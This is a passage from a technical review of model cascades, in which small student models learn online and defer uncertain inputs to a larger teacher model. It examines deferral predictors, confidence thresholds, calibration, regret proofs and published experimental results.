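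The guarantee also doesn't cover a student that learns from a noisy teacher. The algorithm only narrows down a fixed set of classifiers, and it treats labels obtained by deferring as true, so one wrong label can permanently remove the best classifier. In experiments on photographs and gas-sensor readings, none of the 600 classifiers was free of errors, so Gangrade and colleagues removed only those whose observed mistakes exceeded an allowance. This more tolerant version made few excess mistakes and almost no excess deferrals. It is the version needed with a noisy teacher, but the proofs don't cover it.

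A system that reuses stored answers has a similar problem, because it gets no feedback on whether an old answer suited a new request unless someone checks. In *Multi-Turn Semantic Caching for Low-Cost LLM Serving* (Atalar, Beyene and colleagues, 2026), a language model judges a random share ζ of reused answers, and the system uses these verdicts to learn when reuse is safe. The regret bound's term for learning the risk of reuse is proportional to 1/√ζ, so checking 25% of reuses doubles the term compared with checking all of them, and checking 2% makes it about seven times as large. The online experiments used the judge's verdict on every reused answer, so they did not test how well the system learns from sparse checks.

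## Predicting whether the student is right

An operator can also use the teacher's labels to train a second, much smaller model that predicts from the student's output whether the student's answer is right. Nie and colleagues base deferral on this kind of prediction instead of on the student's confidence. The smaller model keeps training while the student changes, so it can adapt when the student's accuracy at a given confidence, such as 0.90, shifts. Its input and training labels limit what it can learn.

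### Training on disagreements

Each student has its own predictor, a small neural network that takes the student's probability vector p and outputs a number f(p) between 0 and 1. When the teacher labels a post, the system sets a target d to 1 if the label differs from the student's most probable class and to 0 if it matches. It then adjusts the predictor to reduce the squared error (f(p) − d)², leaving the student's parameters unchanged. The cascade defers a post when f(p) is above 0.5.

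Suppose the student gives a post a probability of 0.62 for "not hateful", the predictor outputs 0.30, and the teacher labels the post hateful. The target is 1 because the student and teacher disagree, so the squared error is 0.49, and the update raises the predictor's output for scores near 0.62. If the teacher disagrees with the student on 35% of the posts with this score, the expected squared error for an output f is 0.35(1 − f)² + 0.65f², which is smallest at f = 0.35. With enough data and a student that doesn't change, the output settles at the share of posts with that score on which the student and teacher disagree.

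The predictor needs very little computation. Nie and colleagues count 897 arithmetic operations per prediction, compared with about 169,000 for logistic regression, their smallest student. Labels are more limited than computation. In the forum run with a budget of 507 teacher calls, spreading the labels evenly over ten confidence ranges would give about 50 per range. If the true disagreement rate in a range is 20%, an estimate from 50 labels has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points. Older labels also describe earlier versions of the student.

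The order of the updates also matters. In the pseudocode, the students train on the stored labels before the predictors train. If the predictors learned from the students' new answers, disagreement would look rarer than it is on new posts, because the students would have just trained on the same posts. Using the students' answers from before the update would avoid this, but the pseudocode doesn't specify which answers to use.

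### What one number can repair

With two classes, the probability vector contains only one independent number, such as the probability q that a post is hateful. The predictor is then a curve that gives the expected disagreement rate for each value of q. If the student has become overconfident by the same amount on both classes, the curve corrects the confidence values but ranks posts in the same order, so using it to defer has the same effect as choosing a new threshold.

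The predictor can do more than a single confidence threshold when the two classes need different treatment. In the earlier example of a heated dispute, "not hateful" answers with a confidence of 0.90 (q = 0.10) were less reliable than "hateful" answers with a confidence of 0.80 (q = 0.80). Given enough recent and accurate labels at those scores, the predictor would learn outputs of 0.31 and 0.06 respectively, which reverses their order by confidence. A single threshold can't do this because it treats q = 0.10 and q = 0.90 alike.

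A predictor can also undo a uniform shift in the student's logits, such as the one that follows an early batch of mostly harmless posts. But it must give the same output for any two posts with the same q. Suppose that, at one value of q, half the posts contain slang and the student is right on 60% of them, while the other half are plain and the student is right on 95%. The predictor outputs the average error rate, 22.5%, for every post. If the operator can defer half of these posts, deferring at random leaves the student with 77.5% accuracy on the rest, whereas deferring the ones with slang would leave it with 95%.

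Rabanser and Papernot call this kind of loss ranking error. They define it as the student's average chance of being right on the best possible selection of a given size, minus its average chance on the selection actually kept. Here it is 17.5 percentage points. They found that only calibrators with access to richer features of the input meaningfully improved the ordering. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), which includes a version of the same analysis, also credits non-monotone calibrators, which can give a higher corrected score to an input with a lower original score.

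With more than two classes, the probability vector contains more information. Nie and colleagues use a stream of sentences labelled with seven emotions. On this stream, a predictor could learn that, at the same confidence, the student is less reliable when its two leading classes are "shame" and "guilt" than when they are "joy" and "anger".

### A cut-off that should never defer

Suppose a two-class student is calibrated against the teacher's labels, so that, for example, the teacher agrees with 80% of the answers the student gives with a confidence of 0.8. A fully trained predictor then outputs 1 minus the student's confidence. With two classes, confidence is never below 0.5, so the output never exceeds the cut-off of 0.5 and the cascade never defers. Three of the four streams in Nie and colleagues' experiments have two classes. With seven classes, confidence can be as low as 1/7, and the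 same cut-off defers every post with a confidence below 0.5.

In a two-class task, a predictor output above 0.5 means the teacher would choose the other class more often than not. This can happen when a student is badly miscalibrated. Suppose a shift in the logits gives "not hateful" a probability of 0.73 on posts that the teacher calls hateful 62% of the time. The predictor's output should then reach 0.62 and trigger deferral, but the system could also improve its agreement with the teacher by reversing the student's answer, without calling the teacher.

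The best cut-off also depends on the penalty c for each call to the teacher. If the teacher is always right, the best rule defers when the student's probability of error is above c. A cut-off of 0.5 is therefore best only if the penalty for a call is half the penalty for an error. If c is 0.1, the cut-off should be 0.1.

The cascades in the experiments did defer, and the cost term in the overall objective offers one explanation. The text gives the squared error as the predictors' objective, but the pseudocode updates them on the cascade's total cost. For one student and an infallible teacher, the expected cost of a post is

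f · c + (1 − f) · e

where f is the probability of deferral, e is the student's probability of error and c is the weighted penalty for a call. If e = 0.3 and c = 0.1, this equals 0.3 − 0.2f, which is smallest at f = 1. Training on this cost pushes f towards 1 whenever e is greater than c, and towards 0 whenever e is smaller. A cut-off of 0.5 on f then works well, because f is no longer an estimate of the error rate. For a calibrated student, the result is a confidence threshold of 1 − c.

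The cost term probably played some part, since Nie and colleagues varied its weight to get different numbers of teacher calls, and the squared-error objective doesn't include that weight. Training on the sum of the two objectives would also produce deferrals. With equal weights, the best output is 1.5e − 0.5c, which exceeds 0.5 when e is above (1 + c)/3. At c = 0.1, a calibrated student would defer a post when its confidence in its own answer is below about 0.63.

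Some deferrals may also be random, because the pseudocode defers each post with probability f, although the text describes a fixed cut-off. With random draws, an output of 0.05 would send about one in 20 such posts to the teacher. This would use teacher calls on posts the student usually gets right, but it would also provide labels for some of the student's confident answers. The operator could weight those labels using the known deferral probabilities.

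The tables of settings also list a "calibration factor" between 0.15 and 0.45 for each student, which the paper never defines. For the forum posts, it is 0.4 for both the logistic regression and BERT-base. The factor might be the cut-off the system used, since every value is below 0.5. A cut-off of 0.4 would defer a calibrated two-class student's answers when confidence is below 0.6. The factor might instead be a weight on one of the objectives. Nie and colleagues write that their method removes the need to set confidence thresholds by hand, but if the factor is a cut-off, they replaced one threshold with another, chosen by grid search on separate data.

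Their convergence proof doesn't resolve the question because it replaces each student's loss with a single limiting value and compares that value with the penalty for a call. The best rule in the proof therefore defers every input or none, but a useful rule has to defer some inputs and not others.

### Disagreement is not error

Suppose the student is wrong on 20% of posts, the teacher is wrong on 10%, and both are wrong on 8%.

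| | Teacher right | Teacher wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Student right | 78% | 2% |
| Student wrong | 12% | 8% |

With two classes, student and teacher give the same answer whenever both are wrong. They therefore disagree only on the 12% of posts where the student alone is wrong and the 2% where the teacher alone is wrong. In general,

disagreement = student's error rate + teacher's error rate − 2 × share on which both are wrong

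which gives 20% + 10% − 16% = 14% here. A perfect predictor of disagreement would put the student's average error rate at 14% instead of 20%.

Missing the shared errors overstates the student's accuracy but doesn't harm deferral, because the teacher would make the same errors. The harm comes from the 2% of posts where only the teacher is wrong. The target is 1 on these posts, as on the 12% where deferral would help, so training pushes the predictor towards deferring on them, which replaces right answers with wrong ones. With more than two classes, the models can also disagree when both are wrong, and deferring then uses a teacher call without correcting anything.

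The disagreement rate can also be high where the teacher has no advantage. The three types of forum post from the earlier example show this, if the two models' errors are independent within each type:

| Type of post | Student right | Teacher right | Disagreement | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Slang | 55% | 95% | 45.5% | 40 points |
| Long | 70% | 95% | 32% | 25 points |

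A perfect predictor of disagreement would defer the ambiguous posts first, exactly as low confidence does, and would give the same poor deferral curve.

Uneven label noise can make disagreement even more misleading. In the earlier example of posts A and B, the student is right on 95% of posts like A and the teacher on only 70%. The two models disagree on 32% of these posts, and the teacher is wrong in 89% of those disagreements. On posts like B, where deferral would help, they disagree on only 23%. A cut-off of 0.25 would defer A and keep B, and both decisions would be wrong.

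More generally, if a student has learned the teacher's label frequencies perfectly, its confidence equals the share of posts on which the teacher agrees with it, so the predictor only reproduces 1 minus confidence. The predictor can correct a mismatch between the student's scores and the teacher's labels, such as one caused by an update, but not distortions that come from the labels themselves.

### Estimating the teacher's advantage

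Jitkrittum and colleagues trained their small networks on targets that take account of the teacher's accuracy. They compared three:

- Diff-01 is the difference between the two models' correctness (1, 0 or −1), the target that worked best with rare classes. The network trains on squared error, and the cascade defers when its output is above c.
- Diff-Prob is the teacher's probability for the true label minus the student's. The network trains on absolute error, and the rule is the same.
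- MaxProb is the teacher's confidence, whatever the true label. The network trains on squared error, and the cascade defers when the predicted confidence exceeds the student's by more than c.

Suppose the student gives "hateful" a probability of 0.38 and the teacher gives it 0.85. The training targets depend on the true label as follows:

| Target | Post is hateful | Post is not hateful |
|---|---|---|
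| Diff-01 | 1 | −1 |
| Diff-Prob | 0.47 | −0.47 |
| MaxProb | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Disagreement | 1 | 1 |

Only Diff-01 and Diff-Prob distinguish a helpful deferral from a harmful one, and both require the true label. If a system without true labels uses the teacher's label instead, the teacher always counts as right, and Diff-01 measures only whether the student and teacher disagree. Nie and colleagues' predictor is therefore a version of Diff-01 that assumes the teacher is never wrong.

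The choice of target can matter even when the input is a single number. Each of the three types of forum post has its own score, so a network trained on Diff-01 could learn the gain from deferring at each score and defer the slang first. If slang and ambiguous posts had the same score, the network could only learn their average gain.

MaxProb is the only one of the three estimators that an online cascade could use without true labels, and only if the teacher supplies probabilities. It would give the best order in this example if the teacher's confidence matched its accuracy, but it would fail where the teacher assigns high probability to wrong answers, as the dog specialist did on photographs of things other than dogs.

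Even with true labels, a learned rule may not improve on confidence. Jitkrittum and colleagues consider a teacher whose probabilities are exactly right. MaxProb then has to estimate the true probability of the most likely class, which a well-trained student already estimates. A small network is unlikely to do this better than the student without new information, such as a fresh set of examples. Bouchard's learned scores for language models improved on confidence by less than one percentage point at best, which also suggests that a better target often adds little.

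### How much data a learned rule needs

Jitkrittum and colleagues bound how much worse a Diff-01 rule can be than the best possible rule. Let g*(x) be the teacher's true advantage, t(x) − s(x), and ĝ(x) the network's estimate. The learned rule makes a different decision from the best rule only if c lies between g*(x) and ĝ(x). The loss from such a mistake is the distance from g*(x) to c, which is no greater than the error in the estimate. They prove that

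excess risk ≤ 2 √E[(ĝ(x) − g*(x))²]

A deferral rule based on an estimate with a root-mean-square error of 0.10 therefore has an excess risk of at most 0.20. This is a loose guarantee, since the confidence threshold in the earlier forum example had an excess risk of only 0.083 at c = 0.1.

The proof then bounds the expression under the square root by the sum of an approximation error and an estimation error. The approximation error is the squared gap between the true advantage and the best estimate the network could represent. It includes whatever can't be inferred about the teacher from the student's output, and more data can't reduce it. The bound on the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labelled examples. Because this bound is itself under a square root, halving its contribution to the excess risk can take 16 times as many examples. The proof also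 assumes that the models are fixed and that the examples are a random sample with true labels.

Small networks can overfit even with thousands of examples. For ImageNet, the network had the same kinds of input as on CIFAR-100, with an indicator for each of the 1,000 classes the student could predict. It had hidden layers of 64 and 16 units, giving it about 66,000 parameters, and was trained on 10,000 held-out images. When the teacher had trained on all the dog images and 8% of the others, a Diff-01 network did well on its own training images but failed to generalise to the test images. Jitkrittum and colleagues explain that the teacher's advantage is harder to predict when the teacher has learned something about the other classes.

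A predictor for a two-class student has far fewer inputs and less room to overfit, but in an online cascade it may have only a few hundred labels. The student also trains on those labels, whereas Jitkrittum and colleagues used separate examples for their deferral rules.

### Looking inside the student

A predictor can distinguish between posts with the same probability vector if it also receives the features that the student computes before its final layer. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) introduced one such network, ConfidNet. It uses an image classifier's internal features to predict the true class probability, which is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label.

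For a wrong answer, this target can be much lower than confidence. If a classifier assigns a probability of 0.90 to a wrong class and 0.05 to the right one, its confidence is 0.90 but its true class probability is 0.05. A true class probability above 1/2 guarantees that the answer is right, and one below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, guarantees that it is wrong. Between those values, the answer may be right or wrong. The true class is unknown when the classifier is in use, so ConfidNet has to learn to estimate the true class probability from labelled training images.

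Corbière and colleagues first train the classifier and freeze it. They then train ConfidNet's five layers to minimise the squared error of its estimate. Finally, they fine-tune a separate copy of the classifier's feature layers for ConfidNet, so the original classifier's answers don't change.

They measured how well each score found errors by the area under the precision-recall curve, where a larger area is better. Precision is the share of flagged images that are errors, and recall is the share of errors that are flagged. They also reported AUROC.

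| Images | Area, confidence | Area, ConfidNet | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, network with one hidden layer | 37.7% | 57.4% | 97.1% | 97.8% |
| SVHN, photographed digits | 48.2% | 50.7% | 93.2% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.4% | 49.9% | 91.5% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.0% | 73.7% | 85.7% | 86.3% |

ConfidNet did better on every dataset, but it always improved AUROC by less than one percentage point. The precision-recall measure shows a larger benefit on MNIST, where errors are rare.

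Rare errors also make such a network hard to train. A classifier with 97% accuracy makes only about 30 errors on 1,000 held-out images. Corbière and colleagues tried training ConfidNet on a held-out tenth of the data instead of the classifier's own training images. For the MNIST network, this reduced ConfidNet's precision-recall area from 57.3% to 33.4%, below the 37.7% for plain confidence. On CIFAR-100, where the classifier was right on 95.6% of its training images but only 66.0% of held-out ones, the area rose slightly, from 73.7% to 73.9%. An online cascade has an advantage because the posts it defers usually contain more student errors than the rest of the stream.

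Predicting the true class probability also worked better than predicting only whether the answer was right, with areas of 49.9% and 48.0% respectively on CIFAR-10. Corbière and colleagues suggest that a graded target is more informative when there are few errors to learn from. An online cascade could use a similar target, the student's probability for the teacher's label, instead of a 0 or 1 for whether the two disagree. But for a calibrated two-class student with confidence p, the expected value of this target is p² + (1 − p)², which rises with p. A predictor that received only p would therefore rank inputs in the same order as p, so any improvement would still have to come from the internal features.

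A more elaborate predictor isn't necessarily better. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), a later paper on ConfidNet, reports that adding layers did not improve its estimates. More inputs could also hurt in an online cascade, because every update to the student can change what its internal features represent. The predictor would then have to relearn how hundreds of features relate to errors, instead of relearning a single curve. The ConfidNet experiments don't test this because the classifier was frozen.

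### Other scores and other labels

An operator can train a confidence score for the decision it will support, instead of predicting correctness. In *Pearls from Pebbles*, Vishwakarma, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied automatic labelling, in which a model labels the examples on which its confidence exceeds a threshold. They found that standard calibration methods fell short and developed Colander, which learns a score designed to label as many examples as possible within an error limit. With the same amount of labelled data, it improved coverage by up to 60% over the alternatives while keeping the error rate below 5%. Choosing which answers a student can safely keep is a similar problem, but a cascade that learned such a score from its teacher's labels would limit how often the student disagrees with the teacher, instead of how often the student is wrong.

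Agreement among several models provides information that one student's probabilities don't contain. *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference* runs an ensemble of models at each level and defers based on how much they agree. The extra models add computation, but the paper argues that the large difference in size between levels can easily offset it. In Nie and colleagues' cascade, the logistic regression has already classified an ordinary post by the time it reaches BERT-base, but BERT-base's predictor receives only BERT-base's probabilities. Adding the logistic regression's probability would give the predictor some information about agreement with almost no extra computation, though both students learn from the same teacher and may share its errors.

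Human labels would address the teacher's errors more directly. *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) describes a cascade with a base model, a larger model and a human expert, who answers when the models are too uncertain. The system also learns from human feedback while it runs. If the human's answer is right, comparing it with both models' answers gives the Diff-01 target, including when only the teacher is wrong. But if the human sees only questions the models are uncertain about, the teacher's confident mistakes will go unlabeled.

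## What experiments with online cascades found

Nie and colleagues tested their correctness predictor only as part of a complete cascade, so its effect can only be inferred by comparing whole systems. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 70B Chat as teachers. Newer models have since replaced both, so the comparisons between methods matter more than the accuracies themselves.

The four streams were film reviews (positive or negative), the forum posts, sentences labelled with one of seven emotions, and factual claims (true or false). Half of each dataset was used as the stream, and the other half was used to train the rival systems and tune the cascade's settings.

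### Accuracy against teacher calls

One baseline was distillation, in which BERT-base trains on the teacher's labels in advance and then answers the whole stream alone. The other was an online ensemble that used the same models as the cascade. The table gives their accuracy with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the teacher. The last column is an estimate, explained below.

| Stream | Limit on teacher calls | Distilled BERT-base | Online ensemble | Cascade | Teacher first, then BERT-base |
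|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (teacher 94.2%) | 1,300 of 12,500 | 85.3% | 86.7% | 88.0% | 86.2% |
| | 3,800 | 90.2% | 88.8% | 92.5% | 91.4% |
| | 5,200 | 90.2% | 90.0% | 93.0% | 91.8% |
| Emotions (teacher 70.3%) | 1,200 of 3,833 | 61.5% | 56.6% | 60.8% | 64.3% |
| | 1,500 | 62.6% | 60.4% | 65.3% | 65.6% |
| | 2,700 | 63.4% | 61.8% | 69.8% | 68.3% |
| Claims (teacher 80.0%) | 700 of 3,256 | 61.7% | 61.7% | 62.0% | 65.6% |
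| | 2,000 | 63.6% | 69.8% | 71.9% | 73.7% |
| | 2,800 | 70.8% | 76.7% | 78.5% | 78.7% |

The cascade beat distilled BERT-base in eight of the nine rows, but the comparison favours the cascade because it returns the teacher's answer for every input it defers, while the distilled model answers every input itself. A closer baseline would use the same number of teacher calls on the first inputs, return the teacher's answers for those, and leave the rest to a BERT-base trained on those answers. If the stream is in random order, this baseline's expected accuracy can be calculated from the published figures. For 3,800 calls on 12,500 film reviews, it is 0.304 × 94.15% + 0.696 × 90.18% = 91.4%.

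By this estimate, the cascade was ahead on film reviews at every budget but behind in five of the six other rows, sometimes by more than three points. The estimate slightly favors the competing method, because the cascade sometimes used fewer calls than its limit. Still, choosing inputs carefully did not always offset the errors of student models that began answering before they had seen most of their labels.

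The cascade did better on the forum posts. Accuracy there means little without recall, the share of hateful posts found, because marking every post "not hateful" would be about 89% accurate. The cascade had 82.7% accuracy and 82.4% recall with 507 calls for 5,352 posts, close to the teacher's 83% on both. Distilled BERT-base had 64.4% recall with a limit of 600 labels, and using the teacher first would raise that to only about 67%. A distilled logistic regression reached 85.0% accuracy with 4,900 labels but found fewer than half of the hateful posts.

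More calls did not steadily improve the cascade on this stream. When the call limit rose from 600 to 2,700, accuracy rose to 85.4% but recall fell to 77.2%. If the stream had the same proportion of hateful posts as the dataset, that means about 175 fewer false alarms and 31 more missed hateful posts. Whether this is an improvement depends on how the forum weighs false alarms against missed posts.

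The often-quoted 90% saving also comes from the forum posts. In the other runs that Nie and colleagues examined in detail, the cascade saved about 70% of teacher calls on film reviews, 30% on emotions and 20% on claims.

### The comparison that is missing

The online ensemble removes the deferral policy. Each model has a learned probability of handling an input, which is the same for every input. The students still train on the teacher's labels as the stream runs.

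The cascade's lead over the ensemble, which ranged from 0.3 to 8.0 percentage points in the table, therefore measures the value of using the input to choose a model. A plain confidence threshold also uses the input. Nie and colleagues did not run their cascade with maximum probability or entropy in place of the learned predictor, so their results can't show how much of the lead came from the predictor and how much any sensible rule would have provided.

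Adding BERT-large, a student with 340 million parameters, generally worked well, but it made the cascade worse on the forum posts. The two BERT models performed similarly there, and the paper suggests that the extra level made the deferral policy harder to learn.

### Longer reviews and an unseen genre

To test the cascade on a changing stream, Nie and colleagues sorted the film reviews from shortest to longest. Averaged over the budgets, accuracy with GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 90.77% to 90.23%. In a second test, they held back all 8,140 comedy reviews in the 25,000-review dataset until the last third of the stream, and average accuracy was 90.85%. Similarly, average accuracy with Llama 2 fell by 0.33 points when the reviews were sorted by length and rose by 0.49 points when the comedies were held back.

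These changes were mild. The teacher was right on 95.5% of the shortest fifth of reviews and 92.4% of the longest fifth, and the words used to praise dramas are mostly also used to praise comedies. Averages over a whole stream also hide short failures. If accuracy dropped by ten percentage points for the first 500 comedy reviews and then recovered, the average over 12,500 reviews would fall by only 0.4 points.

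### What the no-regret theorem proves

The proof by Nie and colleagues that the cascade's average regret approaches zero starts with the online ensemble. If each model's cost is a convex function of its parameters, and each model takes gradient steps of size 1/√t at input t, then after T inputs

regret ≤ D²√T / 2 + (√T − 1/2)G²

Here D is the largest distance between two allowed settings of a model's parameters, and G is the steepest possible gradient. Since the bound grows as √T, the bound on regret per input shrinks as 1/√T. With D = G = 1 and 10,000 inputs, the bound is 149.5, or 0.015 per input. With D = 10 it is about 5,100, or 0.51 per input, so the guarantee can stay weak for thousands of inputs.

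The second step replaces the ensemble's fixed probabilities with the cascade's changing ones, and is meant to show that these converge to the best possible values. It relies on the single limiting loss mentioned earlier, here called ε. If ε is 0.10, the cascade eventually sends every input to the teacher when the penalty for a call is 0.05, and none when the penalty is 0.20.

The proof cites the best rule derived by Jitkrittum and colleagues, but that rule compares differences between inputs, and a single ε is the same for every input. The loss also can't settle at one value unless the stream stops changing.

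Convexity is another problem, because the training loss is convex for logistic regression but not for BERT-base. The cascade's cost also multiplies the probability of answering by the student's loss, and a product of two learned quantities is generally not convex even when both factors are.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the teacher's labels are correct, so a student that reproduced every one of the teacher's mistakes would have zero loss. Because of these assumptions, and because the theorem requires a label on every input, which a cascade doesn't get, it gives no reason to prefer the learned predictor to a confidence threshold.

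### Margin, entropy and committees

Ramírez and colleagues did compare deferral rules on a student that changes. Their student was T5-base, a small language model, and their teacher was OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The tasks were emotions, film reviews, factual claims and multiple-choice science questions. They compared margin and entropy with four other rules:

- Random deferral ignores the input.
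- Front-loading sends every input to the teacher until the budget runs out.
- Coreset defers inputs that are unlike any the teacher has already labelled.
- The committee rule defers when the four previous versions of the student disagree with the current one.

The table shows accuracy averaged over the four tasks and a range of budgets. Final accuracy is the last student's accuracy on separate test data.

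| Rule | Online accuracy | Final student accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.8% | – |
| Coreset | 73.9% | 70.0% |
| Entropy | 74.1% | 70.5% |
| Front-loading | 74.5% | 70.2% |
| Committee | 75.5% | 70.6% |
| Margin | 75.7% | 70.1% |

Margin sampling gave the best overall results because it sent the right inputs to the teacher, not because it trained a better student. On the science questions, the teacher's lead over the student was largest where the student's margin was smallest, which is when a confidence rule works well.

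Retraining didn't remove this advantage. Margin beat random deferral by an average of 2.9 percentage points with retraining, compared with 2.5 points in a version of the experiment where the student never changed. This comparison is rough because the two versions differ in other ways, such as how much training the first student had on two of the tasks. Retraining every 100 requests instead of every 1,000 left margin's results almost unchanged, at 75.8%.

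On factual claims, the margin rule scored 75.3% and the entropy rule 72.8%. With two classes, both measures rank inputs in the same order, so the difference must come from the thresholds or from chance. The margin rule deferred when the log margin was below 5, and the entropy rule deferred when entropy was above 0.5. If both use the same probabilities and natural logarithms, these thresholds correspond to confidences of 0.993 and 0.80, so the margin rule would call the teacher far more readily and use up its budget sooner.

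The design also limits how far the student could drift, because each retraining started afresh and used early stopping, so overconfidence could not build up over a long series of small updates. Nie and colleagues' student models continue training from their previous state, and no comparable test of margin or entropy exists for them.

### Removing the teacher's mistakes

The teacher makes more mistakes on hard inputs, so deferring them produces worse training labels. Ramírez and colleagues measured the effect of wrong labels by discarding them all before retraining, which is possible only when the true labels are known. Online accuracy rose by 0.8 points for the margin and committee rules and by 0.9 points for front-loading. The final student improved by about two points under all three rules. Wrong labels therefore did some harm, but no more to the margin and committee rules, which seek out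 hard inputs, than to front-loading.

Discarding a label also removes a training example, so correcting the labels might have helped more. The test didn't vary the amount or pattern of the noise.

A second check used only the test inputs that the teacher got wrong. On factual claims, students trained with margin sampling classified 49.7% of these inputs correctly, and students trained with front-loading classified 51.3% correctly. The task has two classes, so a student that copied every teacher error would score zero. These students copied about half of the errors, so many of the errors did not form a pattern that the students could learn. Neither check measured confidence, and a student could still be very sure of the errors it copied.

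### A student made of stored answers

*Cache me if you Can* (Stogiannidis, Vassos and colleagues, 2023) used a student that needs no gradient descent. The student classifies a bank customer's message into one of 77 types of request by finding the five most similar messages in a store and taking a vote among their labels. The store began with 231 human-labelled messages and grew with every answer from the teacher, GPT-4.

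The student answered only if the entropy of the vote was low and the new message was close enough to its neighbours. Over 3,080 messages, the system made 1,050 calls to GPT-4 and was right on 82.68%, against 83.05% for GPT-4 alone. Results were similar when a small neural network, retrained after every 100 teacher calls, replaced the voting student. A test on film reviews with GPT-3.5 also gave similar results.

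Entropy can drift here without any training. Each neighbour's vote has a weight of 1/d², where d is its distance from the new message, and a softmax turns the total for each type into a probability. Suppose three neighbours vote for one type and two for another. If all five are at a distance of 1, the totals are 3 and 2, the leading probability is 0.73 and the entropy is 0.58. At a distance of 0.5, the totals are 12 and 8, the leading probability is 0.98 and the entropy is 0.09. The student looks far more certain even though the votes are split the same way. As the store fills up, neighbours tend to get closer, so more split votes fall below a fixed entropy threshold and are not deferred.

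The system still performed well, perhaps because Stogiannidis and colleagues tuned both thresholds beforehand on 1,001 human-labelled messages. Few operators would use that many labels for tuning when they could train the student on them instead. The same paper found that the voting student clearly outperformed GPT-4 when trained on roughly 1,000 human-labelled messages. Stogiannidis and colleagues did not test other deferral rules or different levels of label noise, and they left the question of when to trust the teacher to future work.

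### Streams that change class

The streams so far had a stable mix of classes. In *Efficient Large Language Model Invocation over Dynamic Data-Streams*, Vlahos (2024) tested the system built by Ramírez and colleagues on streams sorted by class. For example, all the joyful sentences might come first, then all the fearful ones. The table averages online accuracy over the same four tasks.

| Rule | Mixed stream | One class at a time | One class at a time, retuned |
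|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 73.5% | 60.5% | 67.8% |
| Entropy | 72.0% | 62.2% | 69.2% |
| Front-loading | 72.7% | 57.2% | 56.2% |
| Random | 68.5% | 62.8% | 70.2% |

When the stream was sorted, the margin rule lost 13 points and random deferral lost less than 6, so random deferral did better. This is the clearest evidence from a working system that a confidence rule can fail when the student keeps learning. A student that has recently seen only one class tends to keep predicting it after the class has changed, sometimes with high confidence. Random deferral keeps collecting labels however confident the student is. Vlahos found that the margin usually fell and the entropy usually rose when a new class arrived, but both scores were so noisy that the rules did not consistently defer more inputs then. Both rules also used much of their budget late in the stream.

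The retuned version retrained the student twice as often, used only the teacher's most recent labels, and adjusted the margin and entropy thresholds to recent scores. Margin and entropy deferral improved by about seven points each, but random deferral still did better on three of the four tasks.

A fully sorted stream is an extreme test, though, because a real forum never has a week in which every post is hateful. It is also easy in one way, since a student that learns which class is current can be right by repeating it. On factual claims, retuned random deferral scored 76.4% on the sorted stream, compared with 67.8% for the original version on the mixed one.

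Confidence-based deferral did better under milder changes. When Vlahos shuffled a quarter of the sorted emotion sentences, margin scored 62.2% and random deferral 57.0%. When the second half of the stream contained spelling mistakes, margin scored 61.7% and random deferral 57.4%. Sorting the sentences by length barely affected margin, as with Nie and colleagues' cascade. The thesis also provides a quick check on the earlier gap between margin and entropy for factual claims. On the mixed stream, with the same thresholds, margin scored 71.6% and entropy 71.4%.

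One of the thesis's conclusions is doubtful. It reports that accuracy rises sharply, from 56.1% to 65.7% for the margin rule, when the classes the teacher finds hardest come first. But each of the five rules has exactly the same result in that condition as on a stream that starts with the longest sentences, so one set of results is probably a copying error.

### A student that learns through its prompt

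Wu and colleagues compared Inter-Cascade with an ordinary cascade of the same models and thresholds. In Inter-Cascade, the weak model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, received a growing supply of strategies written by Gemini 2.0 Flash, while the deferral threshold stayed fixed.

| Questions | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, Inter-Cascade | Share deferred, ordinary | Share deferred, Inter-Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
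| MetaMath (mathematics) | 65.2% | 71.6% | 49.3% | 23.7% |
| NASA history | 71.9% | 72.6% | 26.7% | 22.5% |

In the published figures for MetaMath, the weak model in the ordinary cascade kept the 50.7% of questions on which it was above the threshold. It answered 28.5% of all questions correctly this way, so 56% of the answers it kept were right. With strategies, 71% were right. On NASA history, the share stayed at 75% with strategies, although the weak model kept more questions. This kind of drift is harmless because answers above the same threshold were at least as accurate as before.

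When the system used a less helpful prompt, with similar questions and answers but no strategies, the weak model's accuracy on NASA history fell from about 66% to 28%. Its confidence also fell, so the system deferred 65% of the questions. The answers it kept were still right 66% of the time. The threshold caught most of the weak model's wrong answers, but the system made nearly three times as many calls.

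Wu and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why strategies improve calibration. The theorem assumes that strategies reduce the number of wrong answers above the threshold without reducing the total number of answers above it, which almost directly implies a lower error rate among those answers. The strong model writes the strategies without supervision, so some are probably wrong, but the experiments don't vary the number of wrong strategies.

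### Learned and plain rules side by side

None of the experiments above tests the learned predictor directly, which would require running the same student on the same stream with the same teacher budget, once with the predictor and once with a plain threshold. The closest studies from 2026 each lack part of this comparison.

*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) compares a learned deferral rule with deferral by top probability in a preregistered analysis of fixed models, where a small model defers to Gemma 4 31B. The paper detected no difference between the rules at any deferral rate, and its intervals rule out a loss of more than 0.48 percentage points or a gain of more than 0.41. There was little to gain because the larger model corrected few of the smaller one's errors. In one setting, deferring 10% of the inputs lowered accuracy from 94.1%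 to 92.9%.

*StreamSense* (2026) builds both kinds of rule for a system that analyses social signals, such as sentiment, in a stream. One is a small network that uses a large model's past scores to predict whether that model's current answer is right. The other is a confidence threshold that falls the longer the system goes without answering. But deferring at this stage means waiting for more context, with no stronger model to call.

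*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a deferral rule that learns during service from the expert's feedback on deferred queries. The rule sorts queries into levels by confidence score and estimates how often the student model is right at each level. The paper treats the accuracy at each level as an unknown constant, so the student itself does not learn during service.

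## Adjusting thresholds and calibration while the stream runs

An operator who can't stop the student from drifting can keep correcting its scores or adjusting the threshold to compensate. Most methods for this were developed for a fixed model on changing data, and many assume that a label arrives for every input.

### Refitting a correction on recent labels

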